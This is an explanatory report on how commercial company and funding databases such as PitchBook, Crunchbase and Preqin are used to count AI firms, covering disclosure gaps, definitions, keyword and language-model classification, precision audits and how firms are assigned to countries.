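# Measuring Who Builds AI, and Where, from Commercial Company Databases

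## What company and funding databases record

Commercial company databases hold records on firms, their investors and the deals between them. Crunchbase, PitchBook, Preqin and CB Insights are among the best known. Private vendors compile the records and charge for some or all of the access. Their customers want to invest in companies, buy them or sell to them. Researchers, governments and forecasters also use these databases to count the firms that make AI, locate them and add up their funding. Official statistics are of little help with this. According to the technology news site IO+, government datasets track the founding of firms and their employment but often lack information on founders, financing or innovation.

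Most of these databases began as records of venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young companies in return for part ownership. Few companies receive it: from 2009 to 2013, an average of fewer than 1,200 US firms a year received it for the first time, compared with about 600,000 new firms with employees each year, or about one in 500, according to Kaplan and Lerner (2016), in *Venture Capital Data*. A company funded by its own sales can build AI for years without a funding round, as can a research unit inside a large corporation. The best-known series on private AI investment leaves out companies' internal research budgets, public funding and all listed firms, according to Our World in Data (2026).

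### The vendors and their public users

PitchBook opened in 2007 and belongs to the financial-data company Morningstar. It has more than 100,000 clients, and its business centres on investors and dealmakers. Crunchbase, also started in 2007, grew out of the news site TechCrunch. It covers start-ups worldwide but is strongest in the United States, and sales teams also use it to find newly funded firms with money to spend. Dealroom followed in 2013 and covers Europe in more depth. Preqin, founded in 2003, tracks private equity funds, their managers and their transactions. CB Insights sells to large companies that want to watch competitors and new technologies, and it counts 26 of the top 30 banks among its customers (*State of Venture*, 2026). The Beijing research company Zero2IPO runs PEData, a database of Chinese funds and deals. PEData is a common source for figures on government guidance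 funds, which are state-initiated investment funds meant both to earn returns and to serve state priorities.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its investment figures from Quid, which sells software for searching and mapping text. According to the report's appendix, Quid searches more than 8 million company profiles. By default, the profiles come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid adds Crunchbase data where Capital IQ has a gap.

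The OECD estimates venture investment in AI from Preqin records and explains its method in a note, *Preqin data*. *The OECD Start‑ups Database* describes a much larger collection the OECD has built, which covers nearly 4.5 million start-ups founded between 2000 and 2025 and uses Crunchbase and Dealroom as its core sources. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have used PitchBook deals to study fintech funding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used Crunchbase data in its tracker of companies' AI activity, which its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) closed in May 2026, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

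Several of these public sources therefore share a supplier. If the AI Index and the OECD's start-up database both show a rise in young AI firms, they may agree partly because both use Crunchbase data.

### How a record comes into being

A PitchBook record starts with a "trigger event", which can be a news article, a regulatory filing, a client's request or a hit from one of the crawlers PitchBook uses to scan websites. Staff check that the company fits PitchBook's scope, then look for more sources and build a profile. News is the largest source, according to PitchBook's *Help* pages. One team reads a fixed list of outlets, including the press-release services BusinessWire and PR Newswire, and another uses machine learning to search everything else. A survey team contacts companies, investors, lawyers and lenders every quarter to confirm details and ask for any that aren't public.

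PitchBook builds company profiles without asking the companies, then invites them to submit corrections for free. It contacts a company within 48 hours of publishing a new funding round on its profile. It usually declines to delete a profile built on fair, publicly available information. PitchBook's staff decide how to classify each company, and they may reject a correction that conflicts with its internal rules.

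CB Insights relies more on software. In an undated and fairly old account of its methods, it reported that its algorithms extracted 70 percent of its data and that investors submitted the other 30 percent directly, up from around 10 percent a year earlier. The software first classifies the event that an article reports, such as a financing, an acquisition or a new executive. It then extracts names, dates and amounts, and identifies which company received the money and which ones paid it. Next it groups reports of the same deal and checks whether the database already holds that deal. An analyst approves or edits the result.

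CB Insights treats the number of matching articles, and the reputation of their publishers, as a sign that a deal is real. This helps catch typing errors and confused names, but it is much less effective at catching an inflated figure in a press release, because twenty outlets can reprint the same announcement.

Crunchbase describes a similar mixture of outside contributors, partners, in-house staff and algorithms, and Dealroom combines automated collection with submissions and manual checks. All of them depend to some degree on people who benefit from being visible. CB Insights said investors had become more willing to submit data because they wanted its corporate clients to see their portfolio companies. A start-up working in secret has reason to withhold such data.

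In the Preqin data that the OECD uses, a company's record contains its name, country, founding year, a description of its activities and the vendor's industry categories. Each deal has a date, a stage and an amount, along with the investors' names and countries. Most databases also give the firm a status, such as operating, operating as a subsidiary or out of business. The label that identifies a firm as an AI company usually comes from the vendor's categories or from a keyword search of the description. The headquarters field contains a single place, normally the current main office. A downloaded table has one value in each of these fields and often doesn't include earlier values.

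### Funding rounds and valuations

Young companies raise money in rounds. The names of the rounds are conventions, and vendors apply them by rule. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), the quarterly US report that PitchBook produces with the National Venture Capital Association, sorts them like this:

| Stage | How PitchBook and the NVCA assign it |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | The investors or the press release use the term, or the firm is under two years old and this is its first institutional investment |
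| Seed | The investors or the press release use the term, or a regulatory filing under $10 million gives no investors and does not fit pre-seed |
| Early stage | Usually Series A or B, judged by the series of stock |
| Late stage | Usually Series C, D or beyond, judged by the series of stock |

When the series of stock is unknown, staff classify a round as early or late by the company's age, its financing history and status, and who invested. Under the seed rule, even a $9 million filing by an eight-year-old firm with no press coverage and no known investors counts as a seed deal.

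A priced round sets a price per share, which determines the firm's valuation. If a firm with 8 million shares sells 2 million new ones at $2 each, it raises $4 million. Its pre-money valuation is 8 million × $2, or $16 million, and its post-money valuation is 10 million × $2, or $20 million. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, so its post-money valuation was $965 billion.

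These figures treat all shares as equal, which they seldom are. Investors often hold a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything in a sale. Kaplan and Lerner cite worked examples in which valuations change by 75 percent once the deal terms are included. Those terms are in private contracts, so a database can rarely correct for them.

Many first rounds set no share price or valuation. In a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue at its next priced round, often at a discount. A convertible note works similarly but is a loan. If an investor puts $400,000 into a SAFE with a 20 percent discount and the next round sells shares at $2, the investor gets 250,000 shares at $1.60 each. *Seed funding*, a guide by Carta, a company that manages share records, describes SAFEs and convertible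 notes as the normal form for pre-seed rounds of up to $200,000 and as one option for seed rounds of $500,000 to $5 million.

Hathaway (2019), in *Hidden First Rounds*, explained why databases miss these deals. An unpriced investment does not enter the company's cap table, its list of who owns what, until a priced round converts it, and outsiders learn of it only if the company announces that round. A SAFE from 2024 may reach a database in 2026 or never. Hathaway suspected that the spread of unpriced rounds was a main reason PitchBook's count of first financings for 2017 grew 40 percent in fourteen months, though better data collection and ordinary delay also played a part.

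### Why disclosure is optional in practice

No general rule requires a private company to announce that it has raised money. Companies time their announcements to help with hiring, sales or the next round, and some never make one.

The United States is a partial exception. A company that sells securities under the registration exemptions most start-ups use must file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is due within 15 days of the first sale, which the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines as the date when the first investor becomes irrevocably committed by contract. The form lists the company's executives, the size of the offering and the date of first sale, but not the investors. Vendors collect these filings because they are official and dated.

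Most venture-backed rounds have no Form D filing. In *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, Hanley and Yu found that larger rounds and those with earlier press coverage were more likely to have one. Early-stage firms filed less, as did firms in high technology, biotech and pharmaceuticals and firms with more proprietary information to protect. Young AI companies fit that description closely. In Croft's *The Case of the Missing Form D*, Yu says of firms that don't file, "Our conjecture is they are doing that strategically." One motive is fear of patent lawsuits from parties that search the filings for targets. In *Form D* (2023), a blog post for corporate counsel, lawyers cite confidentiality and the fact that filing is not a condition of the exemption.

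The SEC sometimes enforces the rule. *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D* (2025), a client note from the law firm BCLP, reports that in December 2024 the SEC announced settlements with a fund adviser and two private companies over late or missing forms. Three cases are few compared with the thousands of US funding rounds each year. For AI firms, Form D is therefore a useful second source on deals that are already known, but a weak way to find new ones.

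### Coverage, recall and precision

Coverage is one of three measures of how far a database count can be from the true number. It is the share of real firms that appear in the database, whatever label it gives them. If a city has ten AI producers, meaning firms that make AI products, models or the inputs to them, and a database holds eight of them, its coverage is 80 percent.

Nine firms in that city have the AI label. Six of them produce AI, and three are ordinary software firms with fashionable descriptions. Precision, the share of labelled firms that really are AI firms, is six of nine, or 67 percent. Recall, the share of real AI firms that have the label, is six of ten, or 60 percent.

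The count of nine looks close to the true ten, yet a third of the firms on the list do not belong there and four that do are missing. If precision and recall are known, the true number follows from them:

true firms = labelled firms × precision ÷ recall = 9 × 0.67 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 10

Recall is hard to measure because an analyst can't use the database to find the AI firms it omits. If there are ten AI firms, and the database includes eight and labels six of them as AI, an analyst who checks only the database will calculate recall as 75 percent. The true figure, counting the two missing firms, is 60 percent.

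### One firm through the record

Tarnfield is an invented company that two researchers start in Toronto in January 2021 to write software that finds tumours in chest scans. It has no website, investors or press, so no trigger event occurs and no vendor creates a profile. Anyone using the databases to count AI start-ups that December would miss it, which is a failure of coverage.

In September 2021 a few individuals invest $2 million in Tarnfield through SAFEs. Tarnfield does not announce the investment, and it files no Form D because it sold the SAFEs only to Canadians under Canadian rules. A crawler finds its new website in 2022, and a vendor creates a profile with the correct city and founding year but no funding history. This omission also affects data derived from the profile. Under the rules that ETO applied to Crunchbase data, a small private company with no known rounds had the stage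 "Unknown". The AI Index counts only companies that have received more than $1.5 million, so it would omit Tarnfield despite the $2 million investment.

Tarnfield's founders move to Boston in 2023 and announce a $12 million Series A. The vendor's staff change the headquarters field from Toronto to Boston. The new entry is correct, but a table that groups past deals by that field now counts Tarnfield as a US company from its founding. If the press release mentions the SAFE money, the vendor may also add a $2 million seed round dated 2021, which then counts towards the US total for 2021, when the firm had no US office.

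Until 2024, Tarnfield's website offers "computer vision for radiologists". The OECD's method marks the firm as an AI start-up because the OECD's keyword list includes "computer vision". Quid's search for the AI Index misses the firm because it looks only for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". In 2024 Tarnfield changes the description to "an AI platform for hospitals", and the firm enters the Quid results although its software is the same. The label applies to the company rather than to individual deals, so Tarnfield's 2021 and 2023 funding rounds are then added to the AI totals for those years.

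A German maker of medical scanners buys Tarnfield in 2026 for an undisclosed price, renames the product and takes the website down. The status field may still list Tarnfield as operating until somebody reports the sale. Renaming can also make records hard to trace. Kaplan and Lerner found that two older databases, VentureXpert and VentureSource, indexed companies only by their latest name, which makes it hard to match a renamed firm to earlier records. Even when an entry is accurate, researchers must decide whether to count a subsidiary's work under its parent. ETO credited a subsidiary's patents and papers to its parent where it had mapped the two, so the Boston team's would have counted towards a company in Germany, even though the team was still writing the same software in Boston.

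## Deciding which firms count as building AI

Recent counts of the firms building AI in the United Kingdom range from one to several thousand, mainly because they use different definitions. Each definition suits a different question.

| UK count | What it covers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,392 | Companies and universities that develop AI and registered between 2000 and 2024 | How large is the whole sector, and where in the country are its members? |
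| 172 | AI companies newly funded in 2025, with more than $1.5 million raised | Are investors backing new AI firms? |
| 40 | AI producers worth more than $500 million, listed or private | Which established firms supply AI or the inputs to it? |
| 1 | Notable models of 2025 with an author at a UK institution | Does the country produce prominent models? |

Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026) compiled the list of 4,392 organisations for *Code, Capital, and Clusters*. They started from WAIFinder, a directory of 3,280 AI organisations from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation. They kept companies and universities, dropped incubators and funding bodies, and used glass.ai, whose software reads company websites, to look for newer entrants. They took registration years and status from Companies House, the national company register, and LinkedIn. The total includes 478 organisations that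 had dissolved by the end of 2024, leaving about 3,900 active.

Ashraf and colleagues also cite a count of 5,862 AI organisations operating in the UK in 2024, up 58 percent, or roughly 2,150, in a year. Their own data contain only 219 organisations that registered in 2024, so new start-ups can't explain most of the increase. The rest were probably older companies that had begun to sell or mention AI, and some that an earlier search had missed.

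The figure of 172 comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which counts companies newly funded in a given year, so it leaves out a UK firm that raised its money in 2022 and has grown steadily since. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts 40 UK producers, including publicly traded firms. It excludes firms valued below $500 million because PitchBook's data on them is relatively poor.

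The single UK model comes from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems. Epoch selects notable models by hand, using criteria such as whether a model advanced the state of the art or is highly cited. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. Google's 12 notable models of 2025 include any from DeepMind, which has its head office in London. The UK's total of one therefore suggests that Stanford HAI credits most of DeepMind's work to the United States.

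The definition also changes the ranking of countries. The UK ranks second in the world by number of newly funded companies, just ahead of China, which has 161. But China has around 250 producers worth more than $500 million, while the UK has two fewer than Israel. On a third measure, China had 30 notable models in 2025.

Worldwide counts also vary widely. PitchBook was tracking 34,900 AI companies in spring 2026, according to Site Selection, a magazine about business locations. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses Preqin data on more than 33,000 AI firms and nearly 85,000 deals. The BIS dataset has 1,246 firms in 32 economies, nearly 700 of them in the United States. The two larger totals are close, but PitchBook and Preqin keep separate records and label firms by separate rules, so their lists could still differ by thousands of firms.

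### Producers, users and model developers

In October 2019 the AI Index brought more than 150 specialists to Stanford to discuss how to measure AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reported that the participants struggled to define an AI company. Susan Woodward of Sandhill Econometrics asked whether the term means companies that produce AI tools, those that use them, or both. Another speaker, Chenggang Xu, had found that most AI projects in China and the United States ran on open platforms from Google and Facebook. A firm that builds on another company's platform is both a user and a producer.

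Most later counts aim to count producers, but they draw the boundary differently. The OECD's definition in *Preqin data* covers companies that research and deliver all or part of an AI system, and companies whose products "rely significantly on AI systems". A company that sells contract-checking software built on another firm's language model meets that definition, and the BIS would also count it, as a producer of applications. A bank that buys the software is an AI user, and both methods should exclude it.

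Counting only firms that develop core AI technology for use in any industry would exclude most firms. *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures, covers about 1,600 European AI start-ups. About 190 of them, or 12 percent, developed such technology. The others applied AI to one sector or to one business function, such as marketing.

Model developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models themselves, are an even smaller group. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Most firms on a list of 34,900 are irrelevant to where capable systems are built, but the same list may leave out firms that a study of AI employment should count.

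A usable definition specifies the date, the kind of organisation, the activity and any minimum size, clearly enough that two people would apply it the same way. One example is "a company active on 31 December 2025 that sells a product whose main function depends on a model it trained or adapted." This definition includes the contract-checking firm if it adapted the model on legal documents, but not if it only sends customers' text to another company's model and returns the answer. It excludes universities and chip makers. An analyst who wants to count chip makers has to say so, and also specify whether makers of phone chips count.

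The AI label applies to the whole firm, however small its AI business. Rishabh and Shreeti put the combined market value of Taiwan's AI firms in 2025 at more than twice the island's GDP. The figure is that high partly because it includes a chip maker's entire value, even the part that comes from chips for cars and phones.

### Vendor tags

The quickest way to label firms is to accept the vendor's tags. PitchBook's research team assigns them based on a firm's description, products and activity in its industry, and it applies the AI tag broadly. Fortune's *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook* (March 2025) listed the most valuable private companies with the tag. The top ten included Stripe (payments), Epic Games (maker of Fortnite) and Canva (design software). When Site Selection reviewed the top 500 companies on PitchBook's list a year later, all three were still there,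 as was Bitmain, which makes hardware for mining cryptocurrency.

The tag has some basis in these cases, since Canva sells image generators and Stripe uses machine learning to catch fraudulent payments. PitchBook sells its data to investors, and those looking for companies with some exposure to AI may want both firms on the list. Someone asking who builds AI would probably remove Stripe and find Canva debatable.

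The AI tag is also too narrow. Rishabh and Shreeti point out that chip designers, cloud providers and data companies often carry PitchBook's "Big Data" or "Cloud-DevOps" tags instead. A download of only the AI-tagged firms includes the maker of Fortnite but may miss a company that designs chips for training models.

Vendors also revise their categories. PitchBook's *AI market map* (2026) divides the field into four segments and more than a dozen subsegments. *The SaaS-Pocalypse Opportunity* (Torrijos and George, May 2026), also from PitchBook, introduced a taxonomy with 209 nodes. If a vendor re-tags its old records to fit a new scheme, the number of AI firms can jump without any firm changing what it does. Saving a dated list of firms and their tags is safer than saving only the total.

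### Keyword lists

Anyone can read the rule that a keyword search uses to select firms. The OECD combines Preqin's categories with a search of company descriptions, and publishes many of its search terms. General terms such as "machine learning" and names of techniques such as "reinforcement learning" seldom appear in descriptions of unrelated firms. The terms for compute, the processing power that AI runs on, are much broader and include "semiconductor", "CPU" and "full-stack".

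Software developers use "full-stack" for work on both the visible part of a website and the part behind it, and start-ups also use it for a company that runs every step of a service itself. The term would therefore match a web agency offering "full-stack development for restaurants" and a chain of "full-stack dental clinics". The term "CPU", which means the main processor in any computer, would match a firm selling cooling fans for gaming PCs. These are invented examples of ordinary company descriptions.

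The effect depends on how the OECD applies the compute terms, which *Preqin data* does not make clear. If one match is enough to label a firm as AI, the count includes the dental clinics. If the terms only sort firms already labelled as AI, the clinics stay out, and the worst outcome is that an AI scheduling app with "full-stack" in its description is listed under compute.

A list of search terms can also be too short. The published terms for generative AI include "stable diffusion", "chat gpt" and "creative coding", but neither "large language model" nor "foundation model". The OECD puts venture investment in generative AI firms at $35.3 billion for 2025, less than the $40 billion that OpenAI alone raised that year. Either the search failed to label OpenAI as a generative AI firm or Preqin recorded the round differently.

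Quid's search for the AI Index covers company websites as well as descriptions, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026). The extra detail on websites helps find firms with vague one-line descriptions. But websites also contain blog posts and feature lists, so a payroll company can match because of a single page about its new AI assistant.

An analyst can test a doubtful term by listing the firms that enter the count because of that term alone, then reading fifty of their descriptions. If most have nothing to do with AI, the term should count only when a clearer one, such as "machine learning", appears beside it. Searches should also match whole words, because otherwise a search for "AI" also finds "retail" and "maintenance".

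### Language-model classifiers

A language model can read a description and judge what a firm does, which a keyword search can't. Rishabh and Shreeti used one to build the BIS dataset, in this order:

1. They took the firms with any of three PitchBook tags: AI and machine learning, Big Data, or Cloud-DevOps. The second and third tags bring in chip, cloud and data companies that the AI tag misses.
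2. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, read each firm's PitchBook description and sorted the firm as a producer in the AI supply chain, a user of AI, or unrelated to AI. The economists dropped the users and the unrelated firms.
3. They reviewed the results by hand, economy by economy and over several rounds, to settle unclear cases and add firms that the tags had missed.

They also assigned each firm to one of five layers of the supply chain, again using the model first and then reviewing the results manually. Compute covers chips, servers and networking equipment. Infrastructure covers data centres and cloud services. Data tools include datasets, labelling services and the software for training and running models. The models layer includes developers of general-purpose models, and the applications layer includes firms that build AI into products for end users. A firm active in two layers gets a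 primary and a secondary role.

Under the prompt, which the paper prints in full, GPT-5 Pro must give every company a role in the supply chain based on what it does, even if the description never mentions AI. It may mark a company as an AI producer or user only if the description explicitly mentions AI or machine learning. A firm that packages chips could therefore get the role "compute" without being marked as an AI producer or user.

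Rishabh and Shreeti don't explain how the roles and the marks combine into the final decision to keep or drop a firm. Using only the marks would exclude much of the chip industry, while using only the roles would let in almost any software company, because the prompt defines applications as end-user software. The manual review presumably settles many such cases, and it may affect the final list more than the model does.

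The economists gave GPT-5 Pro only the vendor's short description and keywords for each firm, and instructed it not to use outside knowledge. This makes the method easy to repeat and keeps the model from filling gaps with unreliable recall. It also means the model can't catch a false description. If a firm tells PitchBook that it provides an AI platform, but its staff actually do the work by hand in spreadsheets, the prompt leads the model to label the firm an AI producer. The economists also set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, which makes both right and wrong answers more consistent.

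The economists checked a random subset of the classifications by hand but published no precision figure. They acknowledge that some subjectivity is unavoidable. For example, they placed the Indian IT companies Wipro and HCL Technologies in infrastructure because it was the closest fit, although both do more consulting than cloud hosting. The UK's place is harder to follow, because the paper names it among the economies where most AI value lies in compute, and two sentences later among those where most lies in applications. The dataset is public, and one person could check all 40 firms.

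### Label inflation

All three methods rely on text that firms write about themselves or that vendors base on it. Firms have reasons to mention AI in that text. HEC Paris' *Forty Percent of AI Startups in Europe Don't Actually Use AI* reported that start-ups with an AI label could attract 15 to 50 percent more funding than other technology firms. *The State of AI 2019* found that AI companies raised larger funding rounds than other software companies at every stage from seed to Series C.

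That premium overstates what a company gains just by calling itself an AI company. Real AI companies may raise more because their engineers are expensive and their products take longer to build. The premium was also shrinking by 2019, as AI start-ups became common. Still, AI firms received 61 percent of all venture capital in 2025 by the OECD's count, so founders have a reason to mention AI in their pitches.

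The best-known check of the label is MMC Ventures' 2019 review of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries. Its staff looked at each company's materials, product, website and product documents, according to TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype*. Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI* reported that they found evidence of AI that was material to the company's value in 1,580 cases, or 56 percent. The MMC report rounded this up to 60 percent, so the headlines said that 40 percent of AI start-ups had no AI, although the unrounded figure was 44 percent.

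Often the firms hadn't lied, although those headlines made it sound as if they had. The Quint's *40 Percent European AI Startups Not Actually AI* noted that third-party analytics sites had often applied the label, although MMC's head of research thought that most of the firms would know how they were classified. MMC also relied on what it could see, so a company that used machine learning heavily but kept quiet about it would have failed the check. The result covers European start-ups before ChatGPT and depends on a standard, "material", that another reviewer could apply more or less strictly.

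US authorities have pursued a few outright false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total penalties. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had claimed AI made the app's purchases when contractors overseas completed them by hand. These cases concern specific statements to clients and investors, whereas a phrase such as "AI-powered" in a database profile is usually too vague to prosecute. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how common exaggeration is.

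Some of the growth in AI firms since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 may come from older companies rewriting their descriptions, though the evidence is indirect. Ashraf and colleagues found the keyword "generative AI" in use among UK firms from around 2015, when few companies outside research used the term. They took their keywords from the firms' websites, so companies founded in 2015 most likely added the phrase years later. The 58 percent jump in the UK count for 2024 also suggests that older companies changed their descriptions.

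An analyst could compare a copy of a database saved before November 2022 with a recent copy, and count the firms in both whose descriptions gained an AI term. Reading a sample of these descriptions would then show how many firms had launched an AI product and how many had only changed the wording. Archived websites can stand in for the older copy, though the archives of small firms' sites often have gaps.

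Evidence that takes money or effort to produce, such as hiring or research, is harder for a firm to inflate than a description of itself. Swift Ventures' *Methodology* describes how a venture capital firm selects companies for its AI index. The firm uses a language model to analyse earnings reports and regulatory filings, then adds data on AI hiring, the make-up of teams, and employees' contributions to research and open-source tools. The index is an investor's product with no published error rate, and small private firms produce far less of this evidence than large ones. The same kinds of evidence help when checking firms by hand, where one job advert for engineers to train models can settle a doubtful case.

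### Auditing a list by hand

An analyst can estimate a list's precision by auditing a random sample of it. The analyst first saves the list with its date and writes down the definition, then gives each firm a random number, sorts by it and takes the first 300. A random sample is better than the 300 best-funded firms, which would be easier to take but aren't typical of the rest.

Two people then check each firm independently, using its product documentation, job adverts, patents, papers and any published models. Each records yes, no or unclear. They compare answers and note how often they disagreed, because frequent disagreement means the definition is too loose.

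Suppose a database labels 4,000 firms in a country as AI, and 195 of the 300 in the sample pass. Precision is 195 ÷ 300, or 65 percent. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.054

where p is the precision and n the sample size. Precision therefore lies between about 60 and 70 percent. The corrected count is 4,000 × 0.65 = 2,600 firms, give or take about 220.

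Unclear cases need to be reported separately. If 15 of the 105 firms that did not pass were unclear, counting them all as AI firms would raise precision from 65 to 70 percent and the corrected count from 2,600 to 2,800. Publishing both counts is more honest than publishing their midpoint, and it shows whether those 15 firms are worth researching further.

The length of the list hardly affects the margin of error. A sample of 300 works about as well for PitchBook's 34,900 firms as for a list of 4,000. A sample of about 385 guarantees a margin of at most five percentage points, whatever the precision turns out to be, and a sample of about 1,070 guarantees at most three. MMC checked all 2,830 start-ups on its list and found that 56 percent were real AI firms. A random sample of 300 would very probably have given a share within six points of that and saved most of the work.

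Audits matter even more for trends. Suppose the same database listed 2,000 AI firms in its 2021 version, and a sample of 300 showed 80 percent precision, which implies 1,600 real AI firms. The raw list would have doubled by 2025, but the number of real AI firms would have risen from 1,600 to 2,600, or about 63 percent. Allowing for the margins of error in both samples, growth would be between 47 and 80 percent. The checkers must judge the 2021 firms on what they were doing in 2021, or firms that took up AI later will inflate the 2021 count.

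A hand check can also correct a language model's count. Suppose the model keeps 2,800 of the 4,000 firms and rejects 1,200. The analyst samples 200 from each group and finds that 170 of the kept firms and 36 of the rejected ones build AI. The estimate is 2,800 × 0.85 + 1,200 × 0.18, or about 2,600 again. The margin of error is about 150 firms, compared with about 190 for a simple random sample of 400 firms. Checking only the firms that the model kept would have missed more than 200 that build AI.

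A precision estimate applies only to the list, definition and date for which it was measured. Multiplying PitchBook's 34,900 firms by MMC's 56 percent gives about 19,500, but that figure is meaningless because MMC checked different firms under a different standard seven years earlier. Even a sound audit corrects only for firms wrongly labeled as AI companies. It misses companies that build AI but lack the label, because they never enter the sample.

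## Assigning each firm to a place

After deciding which firms build AI, an analyst has to decide where each one is. A firm can be assigned to at least five places, and for AI companies these are often in different countries.

| Place | What it is evidence of | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Legal domicile | Which company law governs the firm and its shareholders | Company registers, securities filings |
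| Headquarters | Where senior managers work, or where the firm wants investors to think they do | Vendor profiles, company websites |
| Technical staff | Where the know-how is, and whose visa and labour rules affect it | Job adverts, LinkedIn, prospectuses |
| Model training | Where the chips and power are, and which government could inspect them | Company announcements, data-centre records |
| Ultimate parent | Who can direct the firm, sell it or cancel a model | Annual reports, registers of owners |

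A ten-person start-up in Lyon with a French legal entity and no parent company counts as French by almost every criterion, though it may train its models on rented computers in Ireland. Larger and better-funded firms are harder to place, and they account for most of the money.

### The place behind each published total

Most published totals assign firms to places by headquarters. The *Venture Monitor* from PitchBook and the NVCA covers companies with headquarters in the United States, wherever they incorporated. *2025 Annual European Venture Report* (Rajan, 2026) gives a single country for each company in PitchBook's list of the largest European deals. According to *Preqin data*, the OECD uses a Preqin field for the country where a firm "is located", which could mean its head office or its registered office. Stanford HAI's national investment totals presumably use the location in Quid's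 company profiles.

ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* also assigns each company to the country where it is headquartered. It credits subsidiaries' research to the parent company, so its figures partly reflect ownership as well. Stanford HAI's count of notable models is based on the authors' institutions, which comes closer to counting staff.

Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* shows that the official study of the UK AI sector maps firms within the country by registered office. This is the address on the company register, and it is often an accountant's. Beauhurst's *1 in 4 companies is not located where you think they are* reports that a quarter of UK companies have their head office at a different address. Using the registered office doesn't affect a national count, but it can place firms in the wrong region. The official study therefore includes a separate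 stage that gathers firms' trading locations, according to the *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry.

### Delaware, Cayman and Singapore companies

Legal domicile is easy to verify but a poor guide to where people work. Delaware companies are 4 percent of all US firms but half of venture-backed ones, according to Civicas' *Why Some Startups Move to the Bay Area (But Most Stay Put)*. US investors know Delaware law and often ask a foreign start-up to set up a Delaware parent company. A count by legal domicile would treat the firm as American even if its founders still work in Tallinn or Bangalore. A count by headquarters normally wouldn't, unless the founders also rent an office in San Francisco and list it in their profile.

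Chinese companies that want foreign investors or a foreign stock-market listing often use a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman company, so a ranking of AI firms strictly by legal domicile would credit its models to the Cayman Islands. Nobody publishes such a ranking, but data on investors' countries have a milder version of the same problem. The OECD attributes about 2 percent of AI venture investment in 2025 to investors from the Cayman Islands, or roughly $4.5 billion of the $223 billion with a known investor country. It links this share to differences in tax regimes. The people managing those funds may well work in California or Hong Kong.

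Pony.ai, which develops self-driving taxis, has appeared in lists of China's AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) with Fremont, California, as its headquarters. Its two founders started it there in 2016 and soon opened offices in China. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2024 through a Cayman company, and its prospectus gave an address in Guangzhou as its main executive office. Most of its staff and taxi services are in China.

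The old list entry combined two defensible choices, since the compilers took Pony.ai's nationality from where it did most of its business and its headquarters from its company profile. But an analyst who filters the list for firms with headquarters in China will miss Pony.ai, and one who combines the list with a list of US-headquartered firms will count the company twice. Pony.ai is American for a study of where start-ups begin, but mostly Chinese for a study of where engineers are building self-driving systems.

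### Laboratories with a foreign parent

Google DeepMind has its head office in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. DeepMind started as a London company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, so its researchers now work in the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries.

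Google DeepMind is counted in the UK if firms are assigned by headquarters, and in the United States if they are assigned by ultimate parent. A total of recent funding rounds omits it from both countries because Alphabet funds it internally. A UK minister who wants to know how many leading AI researchers live in the country should count the London staff. A regulator who wants to know who can stop the release of a Gemini model should identify the parent company.

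Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet drug-discovery company in London that grew out of DeepMind, appears in the funding data because it raised money from outside investors. UKTN's *AI drives record share of UK venture capital investment* (2025) put its first external round at £440.8 million. That was one of the UK's largest venture deals of 2025, but DeepMind, Alphabet's much larger London company, adds nothing to the total.

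The Data City, a UK company-data firm, traced AI companies to their ultimate owners and found that 77 percent were UK-owned and 7 percent US-owned. Across all the emerging sectors it follows, 2 percent of companies were US-owned. These shares count companies, so Google DeepMind has the same weight as a firm of five people. A share based on staff would almost certainly show more US ownership.

A change of parent company doesn't always affect a national count. xAI remained American by either measure after SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

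### Two headquarters, or none

Crunchbase stores many addresses for a company but marks no more than one as the headquarters, according to a user of its data in *How is a Crunchbase organisation's address flagged as headquarters*. A firm with two main offices therefore has to appear under one of them. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has large offices in London and New York. UKTN, using Dealroom data, includes ElevenLabs's 2025 funding among UK rounds. A vendor that listed the firm under New York would count the same money in the US total, and an analyst who merged the two sources could count it twice.

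Companies sometimes choose their listed headquarters casually. Silicon Prairie News' *Despite changes to CrunchBase profile, Sojern not going anywhere* describes how Sojern, a travel-advertising firm, stopped listing Omaha as its headquarters on Crunchbase because several executives worked elsewhere. About 75 percent of its roughly 50 employees were still in Omaha, and 15 percent were in San Francisco. A spokesperson said the update "wasn't like it was a big major decision".

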